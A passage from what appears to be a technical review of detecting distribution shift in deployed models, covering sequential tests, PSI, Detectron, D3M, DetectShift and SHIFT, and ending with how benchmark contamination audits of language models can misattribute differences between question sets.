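Analysts can also combine continuous monitoring with tolerances. In *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections*, Choi (2026) considers an analyst who has reweighted the reference sample to resemble the current population and wants to know whether the match is good enough. Giving every case the same weight turns this check into one of the original samples.

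The analyst chooses quantities to compare, such as average age or the share of new customers, and sets a tolerance for each. As cases arrive, the method updates a *confidence sequence* for each quantity, which is a series of intervals that, with high probability, *all* contain the true value. The guarantee of an ordinary 95% interval holds only at a sample size fixed in advance. The analyst confirms the match once the current interval for every quantity lies within its tolerance.

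If any true difference exceeds its tolerance, the probability of ever wrongly confirming the match stays below the chosen level. When the reference values are estimates, Choi narrows the tolerance bands to allow for their error. The guarantee covers only the chosen quantities, so a match on average age and income would not rule out a change in how the two are related.

### Sequential tests on dependent data

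Sequential methods allow repeated looks at the data, but most still assume the data are independent or exchangeable. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors for models that forecast 96 steps ahead. Consecutive forecasts share 95 of the 96 outcomes used to score them, so their scores are strongly dependent.

In a simulation with no change, a monitor meant to limit false alarms to 5% of runs raised one in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when each forecast had fresh outcomes, but in 58 or 59 of 60 when the forecasts shared outcomes. Using only every 96th forecast brought the false alarm rate back within the limit in the simulation when the scoring rule was fixed and correct.

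On real data, including electricity use, traffic and weather, the same kind of monitor raised an alarm in all 180 runs. Han and colleagues found that using only every 96th score lowered the share of runs with an alarm from about 65% to about 4%, averaged over all starting points. Some of these alarms may have been correct, because real data can change. Spacing out the observations means waiting longer for each one. For hourly data, a gap of 96 steps leaves one usable score every four days.

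## Does a detected shift mean the model will do worse?

Suppose a lender's applicants are 90% existing customers and 10% newcomers, and the mix then changes to 70% and 30%. The PSI is

(0.9 − 0.7) ln(0.9/0.7) + (0.1 − 0.3) ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.27

which is above the traditional cut-off of 0.25 for rebuilding a model. Whether the lender has a problem depends on how often the model is wrong in each group.

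| Error, existing customers | Error, newcomers | Overall error before | Overall error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 5% | 27.5% | 22.5% |

The shift is harmful in the first row, harmless in the second and helpful in the third. A test that compares only inputs gives the same result in all three, because the inputs change in the same way. The rotated objects in COIL-100 were a real example of a harmless shift, since the classifier was no less accurate on the new views.

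### From a shift to a change in error

Let e(x) be the model's error rate among cases with inputs x. If p(y|x) stays fixed and nobody changes the model, e(x) stays fixed too, and

change in overall error = Σ (q(x) − p(x)) e(x)

So a shift does harm when the model is often wrong on the inputs that become more common. The error changes by at most the total variation distance multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest e(x). In the first row of the table, this limit is 0.2 × 25 = 5 percentage points, which equals the actual rise. If the total variation is only 0.05, no classifier's error can rise by more than five points. With many features, though, analysts rarely have an upper limit for the total variation, and a classifier two-sample test gives only a lower one.

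Under the same assumption, the analyst can estimate the new error rate from old outcomes weighted by Shimodaira's ratio, q(x)/p(x). The weights are 0.78 for existing customers and 3 for newcomers, which gives an error rate of 12.5%. The estimate fails if the reference sample lacks some kinds of current case. It is also wrong if p(y|x) has changed, because the error rates of 5% for existing customers and 30% for newcomers are then out of date.

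Detecting the shift takes far less data than detecting a rise in the model's error. If the lender knows the old figures precisely, a one-sided test at the 0.05 level needs about 25 new applicants for an 80% chance of detecting that the share of newcomers has risen from 10% to 30%. The same kind of test needs a little over 200 repaid or defaulted loans for the same chance of detecting that the error has risen from 7.5% to 12.5%. An input test can therefore give a useful early warning, even though it can't confirm that the model is doing worse.

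Hospital data can shift without a matching change in model performance. Kore and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 emerged. They fine-tuned an existing classifier to predict 14 conditions. According to the summary in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026), a paper on evaluating monitors that lack outcome data, drift signals from the images and the classifier's outputs could react differently from overall performance. That is plausible, since a pandemic changes who gets an X-ray without necessarily making a fracture harder to see.

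*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* distinguishes the three properties in its title and discusses what action is justified when monitors disagree. It also points out that three large public X-ray collections differ in their patients and in how their labels were produced. A model's measured accuracy can therefore drop at a new site because the labels there were produced differently, even if the model reads the images as well as before.

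### Harm without any change in the inputs

A model can also get worse while the input distribution stays the same. Pullu and colleagues tested this on 20 published synthetic data streams from five families, comparing the first half of each stream with the second. In every stream, the input distribution stays fixed while the rule linking inputs to the class changes at three points.

The categorical measures that compare one feature at a time (chi-squared, JS, KL and PSI) detected nothing in four of the five families. They detected every change in the fifth, Random Tree, but only because the program that generates the streams also rescales the class column. MMD, the sliced Wasserstein distance and KS tests on random projections detected the change in all five families.

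These multivariate tests succeeded because Pullu and colleagues had included the class among the columns. To see why that matters, suppose x is a fair coin toss and y equals x, until the rule flips and y becomes the opposite of x. Half of the cases still have x = 1, and half still have y = 1, so tests on either column alone detect no change. But the pairs (x, y) have changed from (0, 0) and (1, 1) to (0, 1) and (1, 0), and any reasonable test of the pairs will detect that. Without y, only x is left to test, and its distribution hasn't changed, so MMD can do no better than PSI.

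KS tests on every column, including the class, detected the change in three families and missed it in two. Since the inputs were stable, the tests must have detected a change in how common each class was. In the other two families, probably only the link between inputs and class changed. Pullu and colleagues did not run the tests on the inputs alone or on the class alone, so we can't tell from their results how much of the multivariate tests' success came from changes in how common each class was and how much from changes in the link.

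All 20 comparisons contained a change, so a test that always rejects would also have scored 100%. A second experiment partly addresses this problem. The researchers slid a pair of 5,000-row windows along the streams, and in three of the families the MMD p-value fell below 0.05 around every change and stayed high between changes.

Pullu and colleagues recommend adding an outcome or the model's prediction to the test where one is available. Adding an outcome helps. A prediction can draw attention to changes in the inputs that matter to the model, but it can't reveal a change in p(y|x).

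### Training models to disagree

Some researchers have tried to detect harmful shifts without outcomes by using the model itself. The best-known method is Detectron, from Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. It looks for other models that do equally well on the training data but give different answers on the current cases. If such models are easy to find, the training data don't settle what the right answers are, and the deployed model may be guessing. The test has four steps:

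1. Train a new model of the same type to predict the training labels and, as a secondary goal, to disagree with the deployed model on the current cases.
2. Remove the current cases on which the two now disagree, and train another model on the rest. Stop after at most five models.
3. Record the share of current cases on which any new model disagreed.
4. Do the same 100 times with random samples of held-out reference cases, each as large as the current sample. Reject if the share from step 3 exceeds 95% of the shares from the reference samples.

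A small weight on each disagreement keeps this goal secondary to getting the training cases right. With 50 current cases, each disagreement counts for 1/51 of a training case, so disagreeing on all 50 counts slightly less than getting one more training case right. Training also stops early if accuracy on reference data drops by more than 5%. A second version of the test averages the probabilities from all the models for each case, computes the *entropy* of that average (a measure of its uncertainty), and uses a KS test to compare the entropies between the samples.

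Detectron needs the training data and a good deal of computing every time it runs. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a cheaper method called D3M. They train a neural network whose last layer is a probability distribution over possible layers instead of a single one. For a sample of m inputs, the software draws K alternative sets of predictions and finds the one that differs most from the network's main predictions:

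φ = maxₖ (1/m) Σᵢ 1{ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ}

Here ȳᵢ is the main prediction for case i, ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the prediction in the k-th set, and 1{…} is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Before deployment, the analyst computes φ for many random samples of reference inputs. The method raises an alarm when φ for the current inputs exceeds a high quantile of those values. The hospital or bank no longer needs to keep the training data available.

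Both teams used the same three shifts. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer collection of photographs made to resemble CIFAR-10. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from several hospitals, which a classifier checks for the spread of cancer. The heart disease data are patient records from hospitals in different countries. Each table entry gives the detection rates with 10, 20 and 50 current cases.

| Method | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
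|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, disagreement | 37%, 54%, 83% | 97%, 100%, 96% | 24%, 57%, 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35%, 56%, 92% | 97%, 100%, 100% | 45%, 88%, 100% |
| D3M | 40%, 45%, 74% | 89%, 93%, 99% | 38%, 25%, 69% |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33%, 52%, 68% | 14%, 26%, 82% | 13%, 32%, 64% |
| KS tests on classifier's probabilities | 7%, 5%, 12% | 16%, 38%, 87% | 13%, 22%, 46% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 3%, 4%, 4% | 11%, 59%, 59% | 15%, 51%, 98% |

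Detectron's results are impressive for so few cases. KS tests on the classifier's probabilities, the best method in *Failing Loudly*, barely detected the shift in CIFAR-10.1. An ordinary ensemble, which is several networks trained the same way without being pushed to disagree, did nearly as well as Detectron on 10 or 20 photographs from CIFAR-10.1 but far worse on the tissue slides.

The comparison favors D3M. Nguyen and colleagues set its significance level at 0.10, while their figures for the other methods match those that Ginsberg and colleagues published for a level of 0.05. They also left out the entropy version of Detectron, which is usually the stronger one. D3M's results also varied widely between runs: its 69% on heart disease had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

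### Does disagreement mean harm?

All three of these shifts lowered the model's accuracy, so high detection rates on them don't show that a method ignores harmless shifts. Detectron's design doesn't guarantee that it ignores them. Its threshold comes from reference samples with no shift, so the 5% false positive rate applies only when P equals Q. Suppose a model learned from customers under 60 and its rule also holds for older customers. A flexible alternative model could still make different predictions for the older customers, and Detectron would then raise an alarm even though all the original model's predictions were correct.

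Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on a harmless shift, using hospital records to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in the half-years that followed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. They then trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and applied it to groups with a growing share of patients of other ages. Accuracy fell clearly, and all the methods raised the alarm. This is the most relevant evidence for D3M, but it comes from one hospital dataset and one harmless shift.

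Nguyen and colleagues' proof that an alarm implies harm gives less support than it appears to, because no real shift can satisfy both of its assumptions. The first is that the total variation distance between P and Q is at most κ. The second is that the rate at which some alternative model disagrees with the deployed one rises by at least 2(κ + ε) from P to Q, where ε is the deployed model's error on reference data. But disagreement between the two models is an event, so its probability can't rise by more than the total variation distance, which is at most κ.

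The converse, that harm implies more disagreement, does hold if the outcome is an exact function of the inputs and a model of the same type could learn that function. Even then, the alternative models may already disagree so much on reference data that their disagreement on current data doesn't stand out, and the test's power is then only about as high as its significance level. This is less likely when the deployed model is more accurate, because fewer alternatives can match it.

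Real outcomes are seldom an exact function of the inputs. In the lender's example, suppose the model knows only which group an applicant belongs to, and that 5% of existing customers and 30% of newcomers default. The best model predicts "repays" for everyone, with an error of 7.5% on the reference population. An alternative that predicts "defaults" for newcomers would be wrong 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 70% = 11.5% of the time, which is too inaccurate to qualify under the theory. No remaining alternative disagrees with the model, so the method does not detect the rise in error to 12.5%. Detectron would probably miss the change for the same reason.

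The version of D3M that Nguyen and colleagues actually run could catch it. This version draws each alternative prediction at random from the model's probabilities, so a typical set of alternative predictions would differ from the main predictions for about 5% of existing customers and 30% of newcomers. The average disagreement would rise from 7.5% to 12.5%, as the error does. But this works only if the probabilities are accurate on the current cases, and they stop being accurate when p(y|x) changes.

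Both methods assume that p(y|x) is fixed. Detectron is also designed only for classification and, according to its paper, can miss harmful shifts if the model type is too simple for the problem.

### What a few outcomes add

Some of these questions are easy to answer with even a few outcomes. In the earlier pneumonia example, a coughing patient has pneumonia about 30% of the time if pneumonia has spread, but only about 0.6% of the time if ordinary colds have. Diagnosing 20 coughing patients would nearly always show which has spread, because the chance that at least two have pneumonia is 99% if pneumonia has spread and less than 1% if colds have.

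DetectShift, the framework of Maia Polo and colleagues, extends this kind of check to many features. It uses labelled cases from both samples and tests for each type of shift separately:

1. Train classifiers to tell reference cases from current ones, using the inputs and the outcome together, then the inputs alone, then the outcome alone.
2. Turn their scores on held-out current cases into estimates of KL(x, y), KL(x) and KL(y).
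3. Subtract to get the other two: KL(y|x) = KL(x, y) − KL(x), and KL(x|y) = KL(x, y) − KL(y).
4. Find a p-value for each of the five. For the three in step 2, shuffle the sample labels as usual. For KL(x|y), shuffle them only among cases with the same outcome. For KL(y|x), replace the current outcomes with random draws from an estimate of p(y|x), and repeat many times.

The pattern of test results helps identify the cause of a shift. Under label shift, the tests should detect changes in p(x), p(y) and p(y|x) but not in p(x|y). Maia Polo and colleagues created label shifts in two image datasets and a set of product reviews, and found this pattern for many sizes of shift.

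The test for p(y|x), which matters most for separating covariate shift from concept shift, has the weakest guarantee. Its false positive rate can exceed the significance level by as much as the total variation distance between the estimated and true joint distributions of the held-out outcomes. Small errors in the estimate add up over many outcomes, so this distance can become large.

Maia Polo and colleagues applied DetectShift to Brazilian credit records from August 2019 to May 2020, using 20,000 people a month. The task was to predict who would fall 30 days behind on a debt within the next three months. The inputs drifted from the start. From February 2020, when the outcomes began to cover the pandemic, changes in p(y) and p(y|x) made up a larger part of the total shift. The researchers speculate that this was because banks had given borrowers more time to pay and lower interest rates.

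In another experiment, the researchers replaced a growing share of MNIST digits with handwritten digits from another collection, USPS. The tests found a change in the inputs but no evident change in p(y|x). The researchers therefore reweighted the MNIST training images to resemble the new mix, and a simple classifier became more accurate on it. They had set aside only about 310 images in each dataset for testing, so the failure to detect a change in p(y|x) is, by itself, weak evidence that there was none. The gain in accuracy better supports treating the problem as covariate shift.

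### Finding who is affected

An average can hide harm to a small group. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, propose a method called SHIFT that looks for such groups. It needs outcomes from both populations, and begins by splitting the change in the model's average error into two parts:

change in error = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

Z₀(x) and Z₁(x) are the model's error rates for inputs x in the old and new populations, and E₀ and E₁ are averages over the old and new inputs. The part in brackets comes from the change in inputs, and the last part comes from the change in p(y|x). For the lender whose error rose from 7.5% to 12.5%, the part in brackets is five percentage points and the last part is zero.

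The analyst chooses the smallest group and the smallest rise in error worth acting on. SHIFT uses some of the data to find a group that seems to exceed both limits and the rest to test whether it does. It runs this test separately for each of the two parts of the rise in error. If it finds such a group, it then tests whether changes in only a few variables could explain the rise.

In one simulation, KS tests flagged both of the inputs that had shifted, while SHIFT flagged only the one that noticeably affected accuracy. But finding small groups takes a lot of data. With 8,000 cases from each population, SHIFT detected a change in p(y|x) confined to one subgroup in 56% of simulated datasets, compared with 6% for MMD.

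Singh and colleagues also applied the method to a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly. They trained it at an academic hospital and moved it to a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients with little money or insurance. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in one group that made up 41.8% of the safety-net hospital's patients. The variable that best explained the drop was the number of emergency department visits. The researchers checked the records and found that the two hospitals extracted this number differently. After they corrected the discrepancy, the test for harm from a change in inputs was no longer significant. An ordinary two-sample test could have detected this shift, but retraining the model in response would have left the data error in place.

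The other example was a model that predicts public health insurance coverage, trained on census data from Nebraska and applied to Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7% overall and by 19.4% in a group containing half of the Louisiana cases. Updating the model only for the affected group, and only with the demographic variables that SHIFT had flagged, raised the AUC from 0.692 to 0.748. Retraining it for everyone raised the AUC to 0.730. The confidence intervals for the two updates overlap, so the targeted update's advantage is uncertain.

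SHIFT flags a set of variables as a possible explanation when its test fails to reject that explanation. A small sample therefore tends to produce more candidate explanations, and someone has to check them, as the researchers did with the emergency visits.

### A real difference with the wrong explanation

Even when two samples really differ, the analyst can be wrong about why. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, found an example in another use of these tests. Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, and a model that saw the questions during training has an unfair advantage. Auditors try to detect this by comparing questions the model may have seen with questions it has not. Zarzecki and colleagues evaluated three such methods on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct.

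One of the methods, LLM Dataset Inference, measures how predictable each text is to the model, trains a classifier to combine several such scores, and tests whether the combined scores differ between the two sets. Zarzecki and colleagues applied it to OLMo 2, a language model whose training data is public. The method flagged the training questions of GSM8K, a set of maths problems that OLMo 2 had trained on. For all three sizes of the model, it also flagged the training questions of the benchmarks MMLU and DROP, which OLMo 2 had never trained on. The researchers suggest that a benchmark's training and test questions can differ in difficulty, style or construction. If so, the test correctly rejected the hypothesis of equal distributions, but the difference was not caused by the model having trained on the questions.

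Post-Hoc Dataset Inference tries to avoid this problem by creating texts the audited model has not seen. A language model learns to imitate the suspect texts and writes new endings for them. One classifier then tries to separate real endings from synthetic ones using the words alone, and another also uses the audited model's scores. If the second classifier does better, the auditor concludes that the audited model was trained on the real texts.

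With only 2,000 texts per set, the imitations were poor. The classifier that used only the words already had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, and adding the scores barely helped. On web pages from Common Crawl, for example, the AUC rose from 0.880 to 0.899. The classifiers had mostly learned the difference between human and machine writing, which hid any sign of training. The method missed all 16 cases in which the model had trained on the texts and raised four false alarms in the other 16. It got 12 of the 32 cases right, fewer than the 16 it would have got by always answering "not trained". When the researchers used imitations from a generator trained on nearly all the available text, the AUC from words alone fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the method got 23 cases right.

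A comparison without the suspected cause can expose this kind of mistake. For example, an auditor could repeat the test with a language model that is older than the benchmark and so can't have trained on it. If the two sets of questions still differ, the difference lies in the questions themselves.
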